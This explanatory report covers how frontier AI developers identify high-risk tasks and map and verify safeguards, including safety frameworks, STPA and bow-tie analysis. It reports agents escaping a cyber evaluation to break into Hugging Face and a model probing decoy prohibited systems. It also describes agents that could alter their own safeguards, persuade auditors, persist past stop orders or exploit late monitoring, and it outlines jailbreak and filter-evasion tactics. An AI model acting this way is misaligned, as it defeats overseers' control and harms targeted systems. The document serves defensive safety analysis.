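# Identifying and Verifying Safeguards for High-Risk Tasks in Frontier AI

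## High-risk tasks, hazards and safeguards in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their activities, called high-risk tasks, could cause severe harm if a protective measure failed. One example is giving the public access to a model with expert-level ability in biology. Another is testing a hacking agent on computers near a live network. A hacking agent is a model that uses software tools to find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step.

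Both tasks are useful. Students, doctors and vaccine researchers have good reasons to ask a model about pathogens, and a developer can hardly learn how dangerous a hacking agent is without letting it hack something. Each task also involves a hazard, meaning something with the potential to cause harm, even when all goes well. For the public service, the hazard is the model's ability to help someone make a weapon, and for the test it is the agent's ability to break into computers, which the developer wants the agent to use fully so that it can be measured.

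A threat is anything that could cause a loss of control over the hazard. A person might disguise a request for weapons instructions as vaccine research, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run a copy elsewhere. During the hacking test, an engineer might misconfigure a firewall, or the agent might find an unknown flaw in the software that confines it. AI companies also use the word more loosely in their documents, where a "threat model" is a whole plausible pathway from a model's abilities to a catastrophe.

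Safeguards are technical, human or organisational measures that prevent or limit harm. Company documents usually call them mitigations or controls. A filter on the model's answers is a safeguard, and so is an engineer with the authority to stop a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows safety standards that define risk as the combination of the probability of harm to people and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It is never zero for a task worth doing, so a developer has to decide how much to accept.

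### Frontier safety frameworks

Most leading developers make that decision under a frontier safety framework, a published company policy that requires safeguards when there is evidence of a dangerous capability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve covered safeguards for deployment. Nine defined capability thresholds, the levels of ability that require new safeguards, and eight stated conditions under which the company would halt development.

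The frameworks typically work in two stages, according to a 2025 report on mitigations by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers. The developer first assesses the model's capabilities against the thresholds. If the model crosses one, the developer applies safeguards, assesses how well they work, and judges whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release. That judgement depends on the setting as well as the model, since the same model poses a different risk in a sealed laboratory than on a public website.

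Every later step depends on the capability assessment, so a developer that tests a model carelessly and underestimates its capabilities will never consider which safeguards it needs. Seven of the twelve policies therefore include some commitment to capability elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do before scoring it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model's capability level determines when safeguards are due. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.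 A High model needs safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

The Critical rule first applied in 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It also reports that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation workloads stayed paused until they met a stricter security standard. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI released the model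 two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The company had taken a similar precaution in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached the High level for biology.

A threshold applies to a whole model, but harm comes from a particular use of it. In July 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, its agents escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its retrospective testing suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). If that is right, the company had suitable safeguards but was not using them on the task that needed them. This is a good reason to look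 for hazards task by task and to treat a model's overall rating as only a starting point.

Companies also rewrite these frameworks, sometimes heavily. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy paired capability levels with required mitigations and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, describes how a February 2026 version substantially changed the policy. The later text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports and external review of those reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, treats the change as a retreat, and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to restore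 its commitments on pausing. OpenAI is also revising its framework because its models are approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For models covered by the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI keeps a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the older framework but may define catastrophic risk differently.

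### Five families of mitigation

When a model has crossed a threshold, its developer can choose among many measures, which the Frontier Model Forum sorts into five categories by where they act.

Capability limitation keeps a dangerous ability out of the model. In data filtering, for example, developers use keyword filters or automated classifiers to find and remove training documents on subjects such as weapons development. But a user can restore the knowledge by pasting it into a prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples, and a model may still piece together a harmful answer from harmless material. Filtering also removes useful knowledge, since much of the biology that could help a weapon maker also helps a vaccine researcher. Capability limitation is of little use for the hacking test, because there would be nothing to test if the agent couldn't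 hack.

Behavioural alignment leaves the ability in place and trains the model not to use it harmfully. A developer might collect examples of dangerous requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and train the model to imitate the refusals. The resulting behaviour is fragile, and fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block, can sometimes bypass it by rewording a request or breaking it into steps. Developers can keep fixing these weaknesses, but a model trained too hard to refuse starts refusing ordinary medical questions.

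Detection and intervention use a separate system to monitor the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and to block a response, end a session or alert a person. For example, Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers by writing rules describing permitted and forbidden content, using them to generate artificial training examples, and training filters on those examples. All such systems raise more false alarms when they are set to catch more dangerous activity. A simple filter that judges one message at a time can also miss a harmful project divided into harmless-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. More thorough monitoring takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves.

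Access control limits who may use a model and what the model may access. Examples include OpenAI's limits on Astra's most powerful cyber tools and the sandbox, a closed computing environment in which a developer runs a hacking agent. Restrictions on users can block defenders as well as attackers. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber capabilities would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own vulnerabilities. A developer can give trusted users fuller access, but this gives attackers a reason to impersonate those users or break into their accounts.

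The last family, supporting ecosystem mitigations, helps other people strengthen their defences. For example, a developer might support better screening at companies that make DNA to order, so that a dangerous order could be stopped even if a model has already given away the instructions. But the developer does not run these defences and cannot make anyone else run them. Sharing information about threats is also risky, because a description detailed enough to help defenders may also help an attacker.

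Every family of safeguards has a known way of failing, so developers combine them, and the mix depends on the task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. The document also concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. A developer that publishes its model's weights has fewer options, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if the same trick defeats several of them. A request written in an obscure code, for example, might get past both the refusal training and the filter, so developers test safeguards together as well as separately.

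### Verification and adequacy

A safeguard can work as specified and still not reduce the risk enough for a developer to rely on it. Verification means checking that the safeguard is in place and meets its performance standard, a written, testable statement of what it must do, how reliably and under what conditions. The standard is adequate if a safeguard that meets it would reduce the risk enough.

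Suppose a standard requires a biology filter to block 99% of harmful requests, and testers confirm that it does. If each real attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Closing accounts after a few blocked requests would reduce the number of attempts, but an attacker who learns from each refusal would do better than the formula predicts. Whether the 99% standard is adequate therefore depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much one answer helps, and more careful testing of the filter would not determine either.

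*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to base the standard for safeguards on the risk. A developer first states a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then sets thresholds for a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, such as a safeguard's success rate. A risk model, which describes how harm would come about, links the tolerance and the two thresholds, so that fixing any two determines the third. For a given tolerance and level of hacking ability, the safeguard must reach a minimum performance, and development stops if it cannot. Verification then compares the measured control indicator with its threshold, but whether meeting that threshold is adequate depends on the risk model used to set it.

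The US Federal Aviation Administration sets an explicit risk tolerance for civil aviation of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. As an example of an AI equivalent, Campos and colleagues give a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set a tolerance in such terms. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an internal group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards needed to do so.

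Opinions differ on whether quantitative risk thresholds would help yet. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Microsoft's framework, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the understanding of frontier AI risk is still at an early stage. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, lists deciding which safeguards are sufficient among the challenges that the Forum's members face. Microsoft has a point, because a number derived from a poor risk model would give false assurance. But if a developer states no risk tolerance, outsiders can confirm that it kept its commitments but cannot judge whether those commitments were adequate.

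Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which it considered the highest-risk workloads. It did not monitor every run in which models used tools. Even perfect test results on the monitored workloads would not have revealed this gap, because the mistake was in choosing which workloads to monitor.

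### Methods from older industries

Checking safeguards properly is a repeated process. The developer identifies the high-risk task and works out how it could go wrong. It then maps the safeguards on each path to harm, often with a bow-tie diagram, which puts a loss of control at the centre, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. It records each safeguard in a register with an owner and a performance standard, and tests the safeguard against that standard. It repeats the tests later because attackers invent new techniques, models gain abilities, and engineers change the systems around the models. If a safeguard fails a test or the model is put to a new use, the developer revisits the map.

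Most of these methods come from industries that have long handled physical dangers, such as chemical processing, offshore oil and gas, and mining. Nuclear power and aviation contributed probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts using it trace forwards from an initial fault to its possible consequences and backwards from a failure to its possible causes, then estimate how likely each path is.

AI developers have only partly adopted established risk management methods. Campos and colleagues observe that company frameworks generally neither build on the risk management literature nor refer to it, and that they lack a defined risk tolerance, quantitative assessment and a systematic search for risks. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still described the use of established hazard and risk methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited, and judged that some emerging practices may undermine those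 methods. Part of the reason is that existing AI standards mostly predate general-purpose models. The intended uses and foreseeable misuses of a medical scanner are easier to list than those of a system that can attempt almost any task described in words.

The safety case is the clearest example of partial adoption. In other safety-critical industries, it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far influential but too narrow, and calls for attention to the whole life of a system and a return to best practice in safety assurance. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.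 It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they were still some way off because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

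## Finding the high-risk tasks and how they can go wrong

Most of a frontier developer's tasks need only ordinary engineering care. To find the high-risk ones, the developer can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how a model might help bring it about, or start with a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice among the Forum's member companies, recommends doing both.

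### Threat modelling

AI developers borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts begin with a broad danger and narrow it to an outcome that a model would help an attacker achieve, such as a person of moderate skill making a known chemical weapon. They then write a scenario that sets out the tasks the attacker must complete, the model abilities that would help with each, and the other tools the attacker would need. Their evidence comes from workshops with specialists, surveys, forecasts of future capabilities, tabletop exercises (in which participants talk through an unfolding attack) and the history of similar technologies. Records of past AI incidents are of limited use because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, many of the databases depend on voluntary reports and may favour cases that attracted publicity.

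A developer can use a good scenario to decide what to test. For example, if most would-be attackers get stuck because they can't work out why a synthesis failed, a model's skill at troubleshooting laboratory work matters more than its recall of textbook chemistry, and the safeguards have to cover troubleshooting questions too.

The Forum considers safety frameworks most useful for risks with four features. The model adds risk beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The harm would be severe and widespread, which usually means many casualties or tens of billions of dollars in damage. The path to that harm is credible, even if unlikely. The harm could arrive suddenly or be irreversible, leaving the developer little time to react. Every Forum member's framework covers at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and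 dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

Whether a model adds to the risk depends on the baseline. In the framework versions the Forum surveyed, Anthropic compared a model's initial risk with the world of 2023, while Meta compared it with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. A moving baseline lets risk accumulate. Suppose five successive models each raise the yearly chance of some attack by a tenth from the level the previous model left. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the chance by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A fixed baseline would show the total increase, but a company that keeps to one may have to hold back a model while its competitors sell similar ones with weaker safeguards.

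*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines threat modelling as a branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who intends harm. An analyst who looks only for such adversaries could overlook an agent that breaks out of a test on its own, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026, or an engineer who installs the wrong file.

### What a threshold changed for Astra

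Companies turn their threat scenarios into capability thresholds. Meta, for instance, lists PhD-level proficiency in biology as an ability that could be essential to a weapons scenario. Crossing such a threshold doesn't show how likely the harm is. Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, because the harm also depends on who would attack, what they would target and how they would complete the remaining steps. A threshold still gives the developer a definite moment to act, and GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example so far.

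In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that after a few days of internal evaluations it could not rule out that its model had reached the Critical level. It immediately tightened safeguards on internal work without waiting for certainty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

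Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, among the restrictions that accompanied the formal designation in September. National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI had also paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI then tested whether Astra would target prohibited systems when a task became difficult. Astra kept to its task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, tried to reach decoy systems in 56% of comparable tests without production safeguards.

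The threshold also affected customers. OpenAI planned to give advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. Everyone else would use a model with stricter checks, which might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios reports that people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may have to review an action the checks flag. If the model is running inside another company's software, the task stops.

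### Screening individual tasks

OpenAI gave Astra a single rating but needed different measures for training, testing, storing and selling it. Ziosi and colleagues found that many company frameworks concentrate on a model's capabilities and propensities (tendencies such as hiding what it can do). They cover its affordances (the tools and permissions it has) and the setting in which it works less systematically. Including these factors systematically is still an open problem, so the field has no settled procedure for screening tasks.

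A workable screen would ask what the model can do, what it can act on, who can reach it, and whether anyone could undo the harm. For five common tasks, the answers might look like this:

| Task | What the model can do | What it can act on | Who can reach it | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Uncertain, because training keeps changing it | Code and tools, perhaps a network, in many runs at once | Research staff | Usually, if the agent stays in its sandbox |
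| Dangerous-capability test | As much as testers can draw out, often with refusals removed | A test environment that may imitate real systems | Internal and external testers | Often not, if the agent reaches a real system |
| Storing and moving weights | Nothing until someone runs it | Nothing until someone runs it | Authorised staff, and thieves who get past the controls | No, because nobody can recall a stolen copy |
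| Internal coding agent | The latest abilities, sometimes before full testing | The company's code and infrastructure | Employees | Often, if someone notices before other work builds on the change |
| Public release through the company's service | The released abilities, behind filters | Users' files and online tools | Anyone with an account | Only in part, because the company can withdraw the model but not the answers it gave |

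A screen for high-risk tasks should cover stored weights as well as running models. It should also cover tasks with few users, because in the dangerous-capability test a handful of trusted people may be running the developer's most dangerous configuration.

The risks of internal deployment are easy to underrate because the users are employees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives internal deployment a separate section. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how such deployments work. They describe coding agents that can read the code of their own safeguards and are technically capable of trying to change it. An automated monitor flags suspicious sessions, but where the documents give a figure, a person sees the flagged case about half an hour after the interaction ends.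 Human review can't prevent damage an agent does before then.

The answers to the screening questions can change even if the model doesn't. If engineers give an agent a web browser or open a test to outside contractors, they have created a new task and should screen it again.

### Workshops and systematic methods

After identifying a high-risk task, a developer has to work out how it could go wrong. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI described this work in their 2024 and 2025 frameworks. The companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but none described a systematic method for identifying hazards.

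The Frontier Model Forum calls the same kind of exercise "structured". This is compatible with what Mylius found, because a workshop can follow a careful agenda without anyone being able to check what its participants overlooked. With a systematic method, analysts divide the system into elements and ask the same questions about each one, so a reviewer can see what they skipped. Companies may well use such methods without publishing them. Mylius asks them to name their method in their frameworks so that outsiders can better judge claims that a model is safe.

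Older industries have several methods for finding how things can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, analysts take each part of a process and apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to its intended operation. At a chemical plant, they might apply "more" to a flow of liquid and ask what happens if a pump delivers too much. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

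Carlucci and colleagues decided against these methods for their study, mainly because analysts using them tend to trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, and so miss harm that can arise while every part is working. Suppose a monitor correctly scores each session of a coding agent, but only after the session ends, and a reviewer approves good-looking code as soon as it arrives, as the rules allow. Harmful code can then enter the product before the monitor's warning reaches anyone, although neither has failed. Fault trees also assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of oversight may not have. Hazard and operability studies need a clear statement of how each part is meant to work, and they don't account for anyone working against the system.

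The objection is valid but limited, and the older methods are still useful. A team that had thought of the late warning could easily add it to a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues adapt fault trees and failure mode analysis for AI alongside newer methods, partly because they want scenarios that analysts can assign probabilities to. In practice, the methods differ in what they prompt people to look for.

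### STPA, step by step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways that control of a system could fail. Analysts treat safety as keeping the system within limits, and ask how the people and machines responsible for this could fail to do it. Engineers use STPA in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, sets out four steps.

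The handbook uses "hazard" unusually, to mean a system state that will lead to harm under worst-case conditions. An open route from an agent to the internet is a hazard in this sense, but the agent's hacking ability is not. "Hazardous state" is a less confusing name.

Suppose a company updates its public model every few weeks. An evaluation team tests each new model together with its misuse filter, and approves or rejects the pair. A release manager then triggers an automated deployment tool, which installs the approved pair on the public servers. A monitoring team watches the live service and can order a rollback to the previous version.

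The analysts begin with a loss, an outcome that the company and its stakeholders refuse to accept. Here, the loss is that an attacker kills many people with the model's help. The hazardous state is that the public servers are running a model with a filter that nobody has tested on it. The analysts invert this state to get a safety constraint, which is that the servers must run only pairs of model and filter that the evaluation team has approved. A second constraint is that if an unapproved pair goes live anyway, the company must detect and withdraw it within, say, ten minutes.

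The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Controllers send control actions, such as "deploy" or "roll back", and receive feedback, such as test results and alerts. Each controller also has a process model, its beliefs about what it controls. For example, the release manager believes that the pair being deployed is the pair that passed the tests.

In the third step, the analysts take every control action and ask whether it could lead to the hazardous state in four ways: if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. For two of the actions in the example, they might write:

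| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Manager does not install the filter that the team tested with the live model | Manager deploys a model that engineers changed after its approval | Manager deploys the new model before its filter is ready | Manager stops halfway, leaving some servers with the new model and the old filter |
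| Roll back | Monitoring team leaves an unapproved pair running | Team restores the old model but leaves the new filter in place | Team rolls back hours after the first alert | Team ends the rollback before engineers have fixed the fault |

The last step is to find causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a release manager might deploy a model that engineers had changed after its approval. She might know about the change and, with a launch date close, decide that it is too small to matter. Or she might not know, because the approval screen identifies models by name and the changed model has kept its name. The analysts also look for ways to reach the hazardous state without an unsafe order. The manager could order the right model and filter, but the deployment tool could fetch a newer file instead. Or the tool could deliver the right model and filter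 while some servers keep using an old filter from memory.

A search for broken components can miss problems like the one in the approval screen example. The evaluation team tested the original model properly, the screen displayed what its designers intended, and the manager followed the rules.

The analysts use these scenarios to write more detailed constraints. An approval must refer to a digital fingerprint of the exact model and filter files. The deployment tool must reject any pair without an approved fingerprint, and each server must report the fingerprints of the files it is using. Engineers can test all of these constraints, but none would help if the evaluation team approved a weak filter, so the analysts also have to ask the same four questions about approval, the team's own control action.

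### Trying STPA on a safety case

Mylius tried the method on a published sketch of a safety case for AI control, the practice of building safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. In the scenario, a company uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it is trustworthy, and the agent might leak secret code. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent judge how suspicious the agent's work looks. A human auditor checks doubtful cases, and software resets the agent's memory between tasks. For the demonstration, Mylius selected one of six losses and one of 18 hazards, and traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

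Safeguards can fail for organisational reasons. In one scenario, the team in charge of them detects a leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants the research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, a bug stops the memory reset from working and nobody has built a check that would reveal it. Even a working reset might not be enough, since the agent could leave itself notes in files that it has permission to edit. The auditor could also fail if the agent persuades him that malicious code is harmless. For that to happen, the agent's arguments must reach the auditor, which is a technical condition, and he must be open to persuasion, which is a human one.

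Mylius argues that the safety case would be stronger if it addressed these factors, and suggests that less structured methods may miss them. The demonstration supports the first claim better than the second, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and Mylius did not compare STPA with a workshop on the same scenario. He also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

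STPA may not take much staff time. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, although it is a judgement in hindsight about ordinary software. Mylius thinks that someone working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. He proposes that an AI company assign one or two people to a single threat model, record their hours, and compare their results with the hazards the company had already identified. Such a trial would provide the missing comparison.

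Analysts can reuse much of the work when something changes, because each scenario is linked to a control action, a hazard and a loss. But STPA produces no probabilities, so it can't show whether a risk is below a numerical tolerance.

### Looking for loss of control

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. They looked for ways people could lose the ability to restrict, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

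One of the three analyses treated the companies' published frameworks, together with regulations and other official documents, as a plan for running the system, and used a method called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to check it for gaps. It found about 50 points where the plan was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents covered monitoring and access controls in some detail, but did not identify who keeps the access policy up to date or who can pause a model when confidence in it falls. They gave a safety officer the power to approve temporary internal use before a full audit, but gave nobody the matching power to cut a deployment back. Real companies may have such people without mentioning them publicly.

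Using STPA, the researchers identified eight hazardous states. In one, the agent has more permissions than its task needs. In others, it works faster than its overseers can respond, or it influences the tests and monitoring tools the company uses to judge it. An order to stop the agent could come too late because managers need time to approve it or an alert is waiting in a queue. Even a timely order might not be enough if programs the agent started keep running after it stops. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, found the list too detailed to work with, and had another copy of the model group them into 35 general types.

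The remaining method, Functional Resonance Analysis, looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variations in daily work. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures act on every safeguard, so the safeguards all weaken together. A company might also replace its model overnight and leave the monitor adjusted to the old one. And as the agent writes more of the company's code and tests, reviewers can end up judging its later work by a standard that includes its earlier mistakes.

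The researchers conclude that evaluating the model alone would not have revealed these problems. This is convincing, since a test of a model's abilities does not include the company's review queue or chain of command. But they didn't run the older hazard methods they had rejected, so we can't tell whether those methods would have missed the same problems. They also couldn't confirm that any of the problems occurs in a real company, because they had no access to operational data.

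Other analysts with the same documents could reasonably have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. Using a language model may also have skewed the choice of scenarios. Functional Resonance Analysis has a further weakness here, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent deliberately evading its monitor would violate that assumption.

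Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because estimating likelihood and severity would need incident histories and review records that only the developers have. A developer that follows their approach will have a long list of ways to lose control, and will still have to work out which safeguards, if any, guard against each one.

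## How bow-tie analysis maps safeguards onto paths to harm

Bow-tie analysis is a common way to match safeguards to the causes they guard against. Analysts draw the loss of control in the middle of the page, its causes on the left and the possible harm on the right. The lines connecting them meet in the middle and spread out again, like a bow tie. Analysts then mark each line with the safeguards that could stop events from going further.

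The method comes from the chemical industry. David Gill of the British company ICI was already presenting it on a training course in 1975, according to a colleague's recollection in *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996*. Few companies used it for major hazards until after 1988, when explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's report on the disaster concluded that hazards were far too little understood, according to The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*. Many companies re-examined their safety programmes, and Shell adopted bow-ties as its company standard. Aviation, rail and mining now use them too, according to *BowTie*, a UK government news story.

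Companies drew bow-tie diagrams differently and used different terms for the parts. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute wrote *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) to make practice more consistent. It is a "concept book", the CCPS's term for a guide to techniques that are not yet standard practice or that the industry has not agreed on. AI developers who adopt the method are therefore using one that its own industry was still working out in 2018.

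### Drawing the diagram

One of the book's examples is a petrol storage tank. The hazard is the petrol, which is there every day and usually harms nobody. The top event is the tank overflowing, when the operators have lost control of the petrol but nobody has been hurt yet.

The analysts then work outwards. In the book's method, they identify the consequences before the threats, which keeps attention on causes that could lead to serious harm. Here, one consequence is that the vapour catches fire and kills workers, and one threat is that a pump keeps running after the tank is full.

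The next step is to add the barriers. A preventive barrier sits between a threat and the top event. For the tank, it might be a system that senses a dangerously high level and shuts off the flow. A mitigative barrier sits between the top event and a consequence, like a wall around the tank that holds the spilled petrol. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper with the same title as the book, that an active barrier has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. A shut-off valve is only part of a barrier because it needs a sensor and a controller to trigger it.

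Barriers can fail, so the analysts add degradation factors, the conditions that weaken them. For example, a technician might service the shut-off system and forget to reconnect it. A degradation control, such as a written procedure for testing the system after every repair, guards against this. The analysts draw the procedure on a side branch because it helps the shut-off system work but can't stop petrol from overflowing itself. Training and audits usually belong on side branches too, or in the company's general management system if they affect nearly every barrier. The book also treats human error as a degradation factor rather than a threat. "Operator makes a mistake" is too vague to put a barrier against, while "technician leaves the system disconnected" specifies which barrier is weakened and how.

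Analysts often include too many barriers in a bow-tie. Johnson and colleagues reproduce one from a drilling contractor that counted everything connected with the top event as a barrier, giving 20 preventive and 32 mitigative barriers. A manager who saw all 52 could easily conclude that an accident was impossible. Requiring each barrier to be effective, independent and auditable typically leaves one to five on each threat's line.

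### A worked example: biological misuse

Suppose a company offers a model with expert-level ability in biology. The public uses it with filters in place. Vetted biologists can apply for trusted access, where the filters block less of their work. The company stores the model's weights in its own data centres.

The hazard is the model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The top event is that the model gives a malicious user weapon-relevant help that is not readily available elsewhere. The diagram's left side might look like this, with one degradation factor for each threat:

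| Threat | Preventive barriers | What could weaken a barrier | Degradation control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with an ordinary account jailbreaks the model | Refusal training; a filter that blocks harmful answers; monitoring that closes the account after repeated attempts | Engineers loosen the filter after complaints about false alarms | A separate team retests the filter and must approve the change |
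| An impostor obtains trusted access | Checks on identity and employer; limits on each user's permitted topics | Staff rush the checks when applications pile up | A second person rechecks a random sample |
| A genuine researcher misuses trusted access | Limits on permitted topics; human review of flagged requests before the model answers | Reviewers wave through requests from well-known scientists | Managers plant test requests and track how reviewers handle them |
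| A thief copies the weights and runs the model privately | Encryption; a rule that two people must approve access; limits on data leaving the network | Engineers grant a temporary exception and forget about it | Exceptions expire automatically |

On the jailbreak path, if a request disguised as vaccine research gets past the model's refusal training, the filter can still block the answer based on its content. Account monitoring counts as a preventive barrier only if it closes the account before the attacker has received enough information to cause harm. If a reviewer reads the conversation the next morning, the monitoring belongs on the right side of the diagram, with the measures that limit the consequences.

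Misuse of trusted access takes up two rows because different barriers stop an impostor and a genuine researcher with bad intentions. Identity checks can catch the impostor, but the researcher would pass them with their real identity. If the analysts had listed a single threat, they would have credited identity checks with stopping both.

The theft path depends entirely on security, because a thief can remove both the filter and the refusal training. Removing dangerous material from the training data would help on all four paths because it would reduce the hazard, so it belongs with the hazard at the top of the diagram rather than on any one path.

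The first consequence on the right is that the attacker makes and releases a pathogen that kills many people. The company might notice the conversation afterwards and close the account before the attacker returns for help with the next step. It could also alert the police, who might make an arrest. A DNA supplier could refuse a suspicious order. If these barriers all failed, doctors and public health officials could limit the deaths by detecting the outbreak early and treating those exposed. The company controls only the first of these barriers, and most of the others depend on people who may not know the model was involved.

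The other consequence is that the attacker shares the help, or the jailbreak that produced it, so more people can try. The company can fix the jailbreak, look for other accounts that used it, and ask websites to take the material down. But it can't recall what people have already copied, so these barriers are weaker than a wall around a tank.

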